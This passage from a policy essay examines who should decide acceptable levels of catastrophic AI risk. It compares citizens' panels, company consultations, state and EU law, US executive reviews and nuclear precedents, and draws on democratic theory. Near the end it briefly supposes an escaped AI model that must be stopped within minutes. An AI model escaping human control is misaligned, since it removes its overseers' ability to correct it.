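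| L1 | Gives advice | A citizens' panel recommends a delay and the company considers it |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company uses a set procedure to change or veto it | The panel's delay applies unless the board vetoes it on grounds published in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must delay |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically | A panel meets whenever a model crosses a capability threshold |
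| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes, with checks and balances | Public bodies can change the threshold and the panel's powers |

A high level is not always better. If participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, binding a company to their decision could be dangerous. Ovadya and colleagues therefore judge separately how good the process is, how firmly the authority has committed itself, and whether the public trusts the result. They put both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at L1, but the two exercises have different strengths:

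| | Collective Constitutional AI | Meta's 2023 forum |
|---|---|---|
| Level | L1 | L1 |
| Who took part | 1,002 Americans who already knew about AI | 1,545 people in four countries who were willing to give up a weekend |
| Information | Short instructions and answers to common questions | Briefings checked by an advisory committee, and experts to question |
| Discussion | None | Small video groups |
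| Result | Principles that researchers could use to train a model | Ratings that Meta had to interpret |
| Commitment to adopt the result in products | None | None |

Anthropic's exercise could have reached L2 if the company had set rules in advance for editing and accepting the principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, already has more power. It makes binding decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Ovadya and colleagues place this power at L4. But the board's members do not represent the public, and its broader policy recommendations are not binding.

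Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing a decision is strongest when the decision affects outsiders, they cannot easily avoid the effects, and the effects are large enough to justify the trouble of sharing it. One of their examples is deciding which safety thresholds a model must meet before release. Catastrophic risk fits all three conditions, since a person who has never used a chatbot could die in an attack that a chatbot made possible. A chatbot's style fits them less well, because a user who dislikes it can often switch to another chatbot.

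### Samples, framing and changed minds

These exercises involve only a small share of the people AI affects, but a random sample of 1,000 people will usually come within about three percentage points of the population's view. A panel of 60 is more likely to miss a small group entirely. If a minority makes up 2 per cent of the population, a purely random panel has about a 30 per cent chance of including none of its members (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.3), so organisers often reserve places for particular groups.

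Self-selection is a bigger problem. Only 9.4 per cent of the people YouGov interviewed for Meta's forum took part. Statisticians corrected for age, gender and education but could not fully correct for an interest in AI or a willingness to spend a weekend discussing it. About 60 per cent of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, at a time when most people had known about the technology for less than a year.

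*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of how developers give models their values, objects that collective constitutions involve a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' scores offers some protection, because a statement scores poorly if most of either group rejects it, but it does little for a small minority spread across both groups. If 5 per cent of each group objected to a statement and everyone else agreed, it would score about 0.9 and pass easily.

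Organisers can also influence the outcome through their choice of questions. Meta selected the countries and the subject, and participants chose between types of chatbot, with no option to do without them. After the weekend, the share of Americans who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50 to 54 per cent, and in Spain from 66 to 75 per cent. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* concluded that the more people talk about the technology, the more readily they accept it, and suggested that advertisers could benefit by teaching them about it. A sceptic could fairly ask whether a company would pay for forums that made people less willing to accept its technology.

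Chang and colleagues compared how far participants and a control group of non-participants had changed their minds on 36 measures. The difference was statistically significant on 11 measures in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences in each country (36 × 0.05 = 1.8). The discussions probably changed some opinions, but most stayed much the same, and the evidence of change in the American group is weak.

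Some of the changes also did not suit Meta. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, discussion made people significantly more opposed to using past conversations without telling the user. This suggests that participants were not simply adopting the company's preferences. Opinions that did not change are also useful evidence, because a person who keeps a view after hearing the best arguments against it has probably thought about it more than someone answering a poll.

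Letting participants write their own proposals is another remedy for biased framing, as the success of their statements in the June 2023 exercise suggests. But it works only within the subject the organiser has chosen. In Anthropic's exercise, for example, the proposal "do not release this model" could not have become a principle for training a chatbot.

Participants' lack of power is harder to excuse. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the forum as a complement to advice from experts and others, and OpenAI called its grants a complement to regulation. Companies can reasonably seek advice, and early experiments probably should not bind anyone. But by late 2026, three years after the first experiments, none of the main developers had publicly given a panel of ordinary people a binding vote on any safety decision.

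### Could everyone be asked?

Landemore argues in her 2026 essay that AI companies should consult the world through their own chatbots, because no government can reach so many people so quickly. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. Landemore would ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. These questions bear much more directly on how much risk is acceptable than anything the companies have asked the public so far.

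Her plan has three tiers:

1. Within months, AI models would interview enormous numbers of people and draft a short "global constitution" for AI. The results would also show where regions disagree.
2. People would then discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems moderating, and correct it.
3. Citizens' assemblies would meet in every country, alongside referendums where possible. A final global assembly, perhaps convened by the United Nations, could approve, change or replace the earlier drafts.

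The world would at least have the first draft if powerful AI arrives soon, and slower, better discussions would replace that draft if powerful AI takes longer.

Landemore acknowledges that people who use chatbots do not represent humanity, though she points out that men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions and later generations improved them. She also cites an Economist investigation that found that 25 leading models often showed more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. If such models summarised everyone's answers, they could make the world's opinions look more alike than they are. Landemore hopes that using several models, followed by human discussion, would expose these distortions.

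Asking a billion users instead of a thousand would almost eliminate random error, but the results would still be biased because they would leave out people who have no internet access or refuse to use AI. The companies would also be running a consultation about limits on their own products. They could choose the wording of the questions, and outsiders might struggle to check how they turned millions of private conversations into a page of principles. Publishing the questions and anonymised answers would help, as would letting an independent body write the summary.

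Landemore does not expect the constitution to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She suggests that those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or supplies of computer chips. Without such a penalty, a developer could host the consultation, publish the result and still release a model the public had rejected.

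## What the cases share, where they differ, and who should decide

None of the public consultations on AI let participants choose a level of acceptable risk, and elected bodies have rarely chosen one either. The table below applies the six questions about standards to all eight cases, with separate rows for the nuclear and Cambridge decisions because they differed so much.

| Case | Who set the acceptable risk? | On what authority? | Public? | Who could take part? | Who could overturn it? | What followed a breach? |
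|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety goals | Federal commissioners | An act of Congress | Yes | Anyone could comment; invited groups attended workshops | The commissioners or Congress | Nothing automatic, as the goals were not licence conditions |
| Genetic research in Cambridge | The city council, without a number | Local elections | Yes | A residents' board, and the public at hearings | The council, and voters through elections | The rules had the force of local law |
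| Developers' frameworks | The company | Ownership and technical knowledge | Mostly | Staff and invited experts | The company's leaders and board | The company decided, unless a law applied |
| State laws | The developer | Elected legislatures left it the choice | Frameworks yes, incident reports mostly no | Legislators, lobbyists and experts | The developer, or legislators by changing the law | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat breaches in Illinois |
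| EU code and standards | Companies and private committees | The AI Act | Final rules yes, many working papers no | Companies, experts and some funded public-interest groups | The Commission, EU legislators or courts | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, or removal from the market, for general-purpose models |
| US executive reviews | Federal officials | An elected president and a disputed use of export law | No | Selected companies | The president, Congress or possibly a court | Officials could restrict the model again |
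| The Pentagon and Anthropic | Both claimed the right | Military command; ownership of the model | Only once the dispute became public | The negotiators | Congress; courts could review only the penalty | The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing its terms |
| Bills in Congress and Britain's delayed bill | Nobody yet | Elections | The American bills are public | Legislators, lobbyists and campaigners | Voters, through elections | Nothing yet |
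| Company consultations and citizens' panels | Nobody | An invitation from the organiser | Mostly | Volunteers and randomly selected people | The organiser | Nothing |

### Missing limits and interested judges

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the only public body in the table that published a limit on the probability of deaths. Legislators have been more willing to define how severe an AI catastrophe must be than how likely it may be. California, for example, set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The EU requires companies to keep risk "acceptable" but doesn't define the word, and the US government's threshold for hacking ability is classified.

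Leaving the level unstated can help legislators who would never agree on a number pass a law, and it can let officials adjust to new evidence. But it also means that nobody can hold decision-makers to a specific limit.

In the AI cases, developers often judge the safety of models they earn money from, and neither the state laws nor the EU code has changed that. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. They found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided what level of ability was dangerous, whether its model had reached that level and what to do about it.

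Governments have interests too. The Pentagon wanted to buy Claude on its own terms while it was judging whether Anthropic was a security risk. Cambridge's city manager avoided this kind of conflict of interest by keeping research scientists off the residents' board. The companies' consultations still had one, because each company chose the questions about its own products.

Secrecy and the rules about appeals make these decisions harder to challenge. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court, and a company can appeal against an EU fine. A person who thinks a model is too dangerous to release usually has no similar way to object, and may not know that officials are reviewing it. Cambridge's residents had more recourse because they could vote out the councillors who made the decision.

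*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) provides a scale for rating the legitimacy of AI governance. An arrangement is "strained" if, for example, its criteria are proprietary or legislators have delegated the decision to non-democratic bodies. It is "failing" if private actors exercise government-like authority without democratic approval or accountability to the people affected. By this standard, the EU's arrangements look strained, and developers' frameworks looked close to failing before any law required them. Because AI can also hurt people who are not a developer's customers, a developer cannot answer this criticism just by saying that it sells a product and governs nobody.

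### The case for leaving it to experts

The American political scientist Robert Dahl used the term "guardianship" for rule by those thought best qualified. It rests on the belief that superior knowledge gives experts a right to authority over others. As Viehoff notes in *Authority and Expertise*, most people reject that belief, but explaining what is wrong with it is harder.

Expertise is the most obvious argument for guardianship. Few legislators could tell whether a model can find unknown flaws in a well-protected network. But experts sometimes disagree, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report showed, and officials do not always listen to them. The Commerce Department forced Fable offline even though, according to Anthropic, the government's testers rated the model's safeguards highly.

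Small groups can also act fast, as the Commerce Department did with Fable. Their speed is a good reason to let an official stop a model in an emergency, but not to let that official decide alone how long the ban lasts.

Some information, such as the government's hacking tests, has to stay secret. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that such secrecy tends to spread. Van Buuren writes in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that officials in nuclear states have hidden accidents and understated costs, and that the US government takes an average of 57 years to declassify a nuclear document. She argues that secrecy is compatible with democracy only if the government explains what kinds of information it is hiding and why, people can debate this, and the information eventually comes out. The White House's unpublished framework does not meet these conditions, since outsiders do not even know which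 models it covers.

Finally, voters know little about AI safety and have little reason to learn more, because one vote rarely changes the result. But the members of the Cambridge board learned enough to recommend detailed safeguards once the city gave them four months and access to experts. The government also causes some of the public's ignorance, because voters can't form an informed opinion about a framework that only selected companies may read.

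### Dahl's reply

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) tested guardianship on nuclear weapons because he thought few subjects suited it better. He also mentioned reactor safety and DNA research as exceptionally difficult technical problems. He argued that guardians would need moral understanding and the will to pursue the public good as well as technical knowledge. Experts on nuclear weapons had no special claim to moral understanding, and he suspected that their work might even dull it.

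Dahl imagined a choice between two strategies. One has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but almost everyone in the United States will die if it fails. The other is more likely to fail, but would then kill about a quarter of the population. Suppose the chances of war are 10 per cent under the first strategy and 40 per cent under the second. The average share of the population killed is then the same:

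10% × 100% = 40% × 25% = 10%.

Experts could agree on all these figures and still disagree about which strategy to choose, just as the invented advisers Ruth and Omar disagree about the medicines and the poison.

He also cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose to save the 200. When the researchers described the same outcomes differently, most chose the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. Dahl concluded that experts are no more consistent than other people when they face a risk. The experiment also raises a problem for democracy, because it suggests that the wording of a referendum or a panel's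 question could decide the result.

The cases support Dahl's main point, since neither the NRC's 0.1 per cent limit nor an acceptable error rate for autonomous weapons could come from engineering alone.

However, Dahl's argument allows experts to make some decisions. He distinguished guardianship, in which the people permanently lose their authority, from delegation, in which they can take it back. The NRC and the EU's AI Office hold delegated authority. Developers are harder to classify because voters never gave them the right to set limits on catastrophic risk, but a legislature could take that power away by law.

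Dahl also thought that self-government lets people learn from their mistakes, but this is less reassuring when a single mistake could kill millions. He also argued that an imperfect democracy is a misfortune for its people, while an imperfect dictatorship is abominable. That is a strong reason to prefer democracy as a system of government, but it is little help in choosing between a parliament and a regulator that answers to it.

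### What the public can contribute

"Can a technological society remain a democratic one?" asks Fiorino in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*. He is known for three reasons to involve the public in decisions about risk, which the US National Academies later used in their own advice on the subject:

- The *normative* reason is that people in a democracy should have a say in decisions that affect them, even if the results are no better.
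- The *substantive* reason is that ordinary people's judgements about risk can be as sound as experts', and may take account of things that experts miss.
- The *instrumental* reason is that people are more likely to accept a decision if they took part in it.

Cambridge offers some evidence for the last two, because its board added safeguards beyond those in the federal guidelines and its council, which had been divided, voted unanimously.

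The instrumental reason is also the easiest to abuse. An organisation that wants only acceptance can hold a consultation and then do what it had already planned. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that this is now common in public agencies, which have become good at recording what communities think about AI without letting it limit what the agencies do. A developer that chooses whom to consult and which suggestions to adopt can do the same.

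Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, is more concerned with what experts overlook. In *Technologies of Humility*, she argues that governments need systematic ways to assess what they do not know, and recommends that they examine four things: framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. For the Fable order, this might have meant asking:

- **Framing:** Was the problem foreign users, or a jailbreak that anyone could use?
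- **Vulnerability:** Who would be exposed to attack if defenders lost access to Mythos?
- **Distribution:** Who would benefit from stricter filters, and whose ordinary work would the filters block?
- **Learning:** How would officials find out whether they had been wrong?

People can ask these questions without knowing the probability of a cyberattack, so the questions are useful when estimates are poor. But they provide no way to settle disagreements about the answers.

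### The case against "democratizing AI"

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, disagrees with the many writers who conclude that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. He would rather democratize the agencies that carry out collective decisions than add new forms of direct participation, but he does not want to leave everything to companies.

One of his objections is that AI does not need separate democratic approval. According to Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, his reason is that AI affects people's lives only as part of an institution that already has power over them. This is persuasive when a city council uses software to process benefit claims, because the council already answers to voters. It is less persuasive for a frontier developer, which nobody elected and whose models could harm people who have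 never used them. Wielinga and Buijsman similarly argue that search engines and social networks would have little power without their algorithms.

Himmelreich also considers new forms of participation redundant because they overlap with existing governance. This objection is stronger in the EU, which has an AI law and a regulator, than in the United States, where Congress has not passed such a law. But a panel could still duplicate a legislature's work without a mandate from voters.

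His third objection is that participation takes resources, which leads to injustice because the people with the least time and money find it hardest to take part. Fewer than one in ten of the people interviewed for Meta's 2023 forum gave up a weekend for it. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and representing those who still cannot attend in other ways. *The urban right to AI* (2026), on AI in public spaces, adds that cities already pay for consultations about roads and buildings, and that the cost should be weighed against the cost of a harmful system.

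Himmelreich also fears that participation can create moral blind spots. The companies' exercises partly support this concern, since they hardly addressed the risk of catastrophe. Finally, he doubts that participation is the right response to the injustices that lead people to demand it. For example, if a police force uses a biased program, a workshop with residents will not necessarily fix the program or compensate anyone it harmed.

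Wielinga and Buijsman reply, more basically, that people affected by an AI system should have a voice even when this does not improve the results, because without one, others control the conditions of their lives. They cite an experiment in which people considered an algorithm's decision fairer once they could discuss and change it, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Perhaps people valued being heard, or discovered that the algorithm had already found the best answer. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, also defend democratisation but accept that it may have drawbacks.

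Himmelreich makes a good case against holding a public consultation for every AI product. It is weaker for limits on catastrophic risk, because those decisions are few and affect everyone. His proposal would have improved the government's handling of Fable. A more democratic agency would have published its reasons and given Anthropic and its users a chance to respond.

### Do grave risks require consent?

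A surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that will probably help. Some people think AI developers need similar consent from the public. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement called for a ban on developing AI that could outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that such AI could be built safely and controllably.

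It would be impossible to get every person's consent. If 99.99 per cent of 340 million Americans agreed to a risk, 34,000 would still refuse. People also routinely impose small risks on each other, for example by driving. Refusing the risk would also harm the people whom Ruth's medicines would save, and they have not consented to go without them.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a weaker requirement. He thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, traffic endangers pedestrians but also brings them ambulances and deliveries. Omar objects that some of the people the poison might kill live where the medicines are not available, so they would face the danger without the benefit.

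"Public buy-in" must therefore mean some form of collective consent, but the statement does not specify which. A poll, a referendum and an act of Congress could give different answers. A majority could also accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority. The Cambridge council's vote may be the closest precedent, because residents had studied the evidence and the people who voted on the risk also lived with it.

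Under the statement, the ban could be lifted only if scientists thought superintelligence was safe and the public also supported lifting the ban. The public would therefore have a veto over the gravest risks without having to judge the technical evidence.

### What AI experts think

Experts on AI do not seem to want guardianship, at least by companies. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 specialists to respond to 98 statements in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. They worked in universities, government, business and civil society. The researchers scored their answers from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement:

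| Who should set the thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Leaving thresholds to companies alone was the least popular of the 98 statements. One of the most popular, with a score of 1.54, was that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. Respondents also preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a system had crossed a threshold.

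The experts gave input from the general public a lower score, 0.66, compared with 1.04 for the people most affected and 1.43 for academic and research institutions. Some worried that people without technical knowledge could contribute little. About a quarter of the experts were academics, so the ranking may partly reflect confidence in their own profession.

A mixed panel may also have been popular because it has a place for everyone. The survey did not cover how the panel's members should settle a disagreement. If the companies want a loose limit and the affected people want a strict one, somebody has to decide, and a panel of organisations has no obvious democratic authority to do so. Schuett and colleagues also ran an open online consultation to hear from a wider public, but only 45 people responded.

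### People abroad, rival states and urgent decisions

A national vote would leave out most of the people at risk. Van Buuren discusses two common principles for deciding who should have a say. The "all affected" principle includes everyone a decision affects. The narrower "all subjected" principle includes everyone a state coerces through force or the threat of it. She argues that nuclear weapons violate both principles, because a few governments can threaten everyone on Earth.

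Frontier AI fails the first test in much the same way. A model built in California could help someone attack a hospital in Kenya, where nobody can vote for California's legislators. The "all subjected" principle fits less well, because developers who release a risky model are not usually threatening anyone in order to control them. The Fable order was more clearly coercive, because it stopped a company from serving foreigners, who had no vote on it either.

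National limits can also add up to a risk that no country chose. Suppose ten countries each allow their own developers a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a global catastrophe. If the developers use the whole allowance and the risks are independent, the combined chance is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000 a year.

Voters in each country would then face ten times the risk they had approved. Only an international agreement could reliably prevent this, and such agreements are slow and hard to enforce. In the meantime, governments could warn each other about incidents and share test results, and a citizens' panel could include people from abroad. These steps would give foreigners more influence and more time to protect themselves, though not a vote.

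Competition between countries makes agreement harder. A country that slows its developers bears most of the burden itself but shares the benefit with the whole world. Governments also tend to sacrifice democratic procedures when they feel threatened. Van Buuren finds that much of the secrecy around nuclear weapons, and some of the concentration of power, comes from governments' assumptions about strategy rather than from the weapons themselves. Legislators could ask whether the same is true of AI. For example, they can investigate whether a six-week delay would let a rival country overtake, though they may have to hear some of the evidence in private.

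Some decisions cannot wait for a legislature, but fewer than governments may suggest. A president might have only minutes to respond to a nuclear attack. But American officials estimated in 1985 that they would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons *first* if the Soviet Union invaded Europe. Someone may have to stop an escaped AI model within minutes, but a company can usually postpone a model's release for weeks, although the people it would have helped in that time go without it.

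Legislators can prepare for emergencies by deciding in advance who may halt a model, on what grounds and for how long. This is especially important because it may be impossible to punish a bad decision afterwards. Van Buuren points out that a nuclear war could destroy the courts and parliaments that would hold leaders responsible. Few AI accidents would be that bad, but a company that caused a million deaths could not compensate the victims.

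### Dividing the work

Experts can enforce limits that other people choose. *The urban right to AI* proposes that residents control a system's objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts work within those boundaries. The NRC's advisers made a similar distinction in 1980.

For frontier AI, a legislature might struggle to choose between risk limits of one in a million and one in a billion, and nobody could yet verify that a developer had met either. The legislature could start with questions that are easier to debate. Should a disaster that kills 1,000 people count as worse than 1,000 separate deaths? Does a company have to show that its model is safe, or does the government have to show that it is dangerous? If the tests are inconclusive, may the company release the model? A regulator would learn a good deal from the answers about how strict to be.

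The rest of the work could go to different bodies, most of which have done something similar before:

| Task | Who could do it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Study the trade-offs and advise on acceptable risk | A randomly selected citizens' panel with its own experts | The Cambridge board, though the city manager chose its members |
| Decide which harms count and how cautious to be | The legislature, which must respond to the panel in public | The Cambridge council's vote |
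| Turn that decision into thresholds and tests | A regulator that publishes its drafts and reasons | The NRC's safety goals |
| Check whether a model passes | Government testers or accredited outsiders | Illinois's audits, from 2028 |
| Stop a model in an emergency | An official, for a limited time | The Fable order, which had no time limit |
| Review the official's decision | A court | Anthropic's cases against the Pentagon |

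The technical work would still involve value judgements, as it did when the NRC chose the area over which to average cancer risk. A regulator could loosen an AI threshold without changing the stated figure by choosing an easier test. The legislature would therefore need to review the regulator's methods from time to time, and the panel could meet again to check whether those methods matched its advice.

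People disagree about how much power such a panel should have. Rippe and Schaber (1999), in *Democracy and Environmental Decision-Making*, would use citizens' panels only to give advice, and only in exceptional local cases. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, go much further, recommending public comments and hearings for low-risk uses of AI, citizens' panels and workshops for medium-risk ones, and shared decisions for high-risk ones, with a veto for each group involved. They would introduce the system over about six years, and admit that it is unclear how to choose legitimate representatives or make powerful companies comply.

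A veto could also backfire. Sahoo and Chhawacharia would include the AI industry among the groups, and it could use a veto over new rules to block precautions the others wanted. A veto over releases would be safer, but it would let any single group keep a useful medicine off the market. An advisory panel avoids both problems, provided the legislature must vote on its recommendations and explain any rejections.

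Under these arrangements, the Commerce Department could still have stopped Fable on the evening of 12 June. But it would have had to cite a limit that Congress had approved, publish its reasons, and persuade a judge within a fixed time that the model should stay offline.
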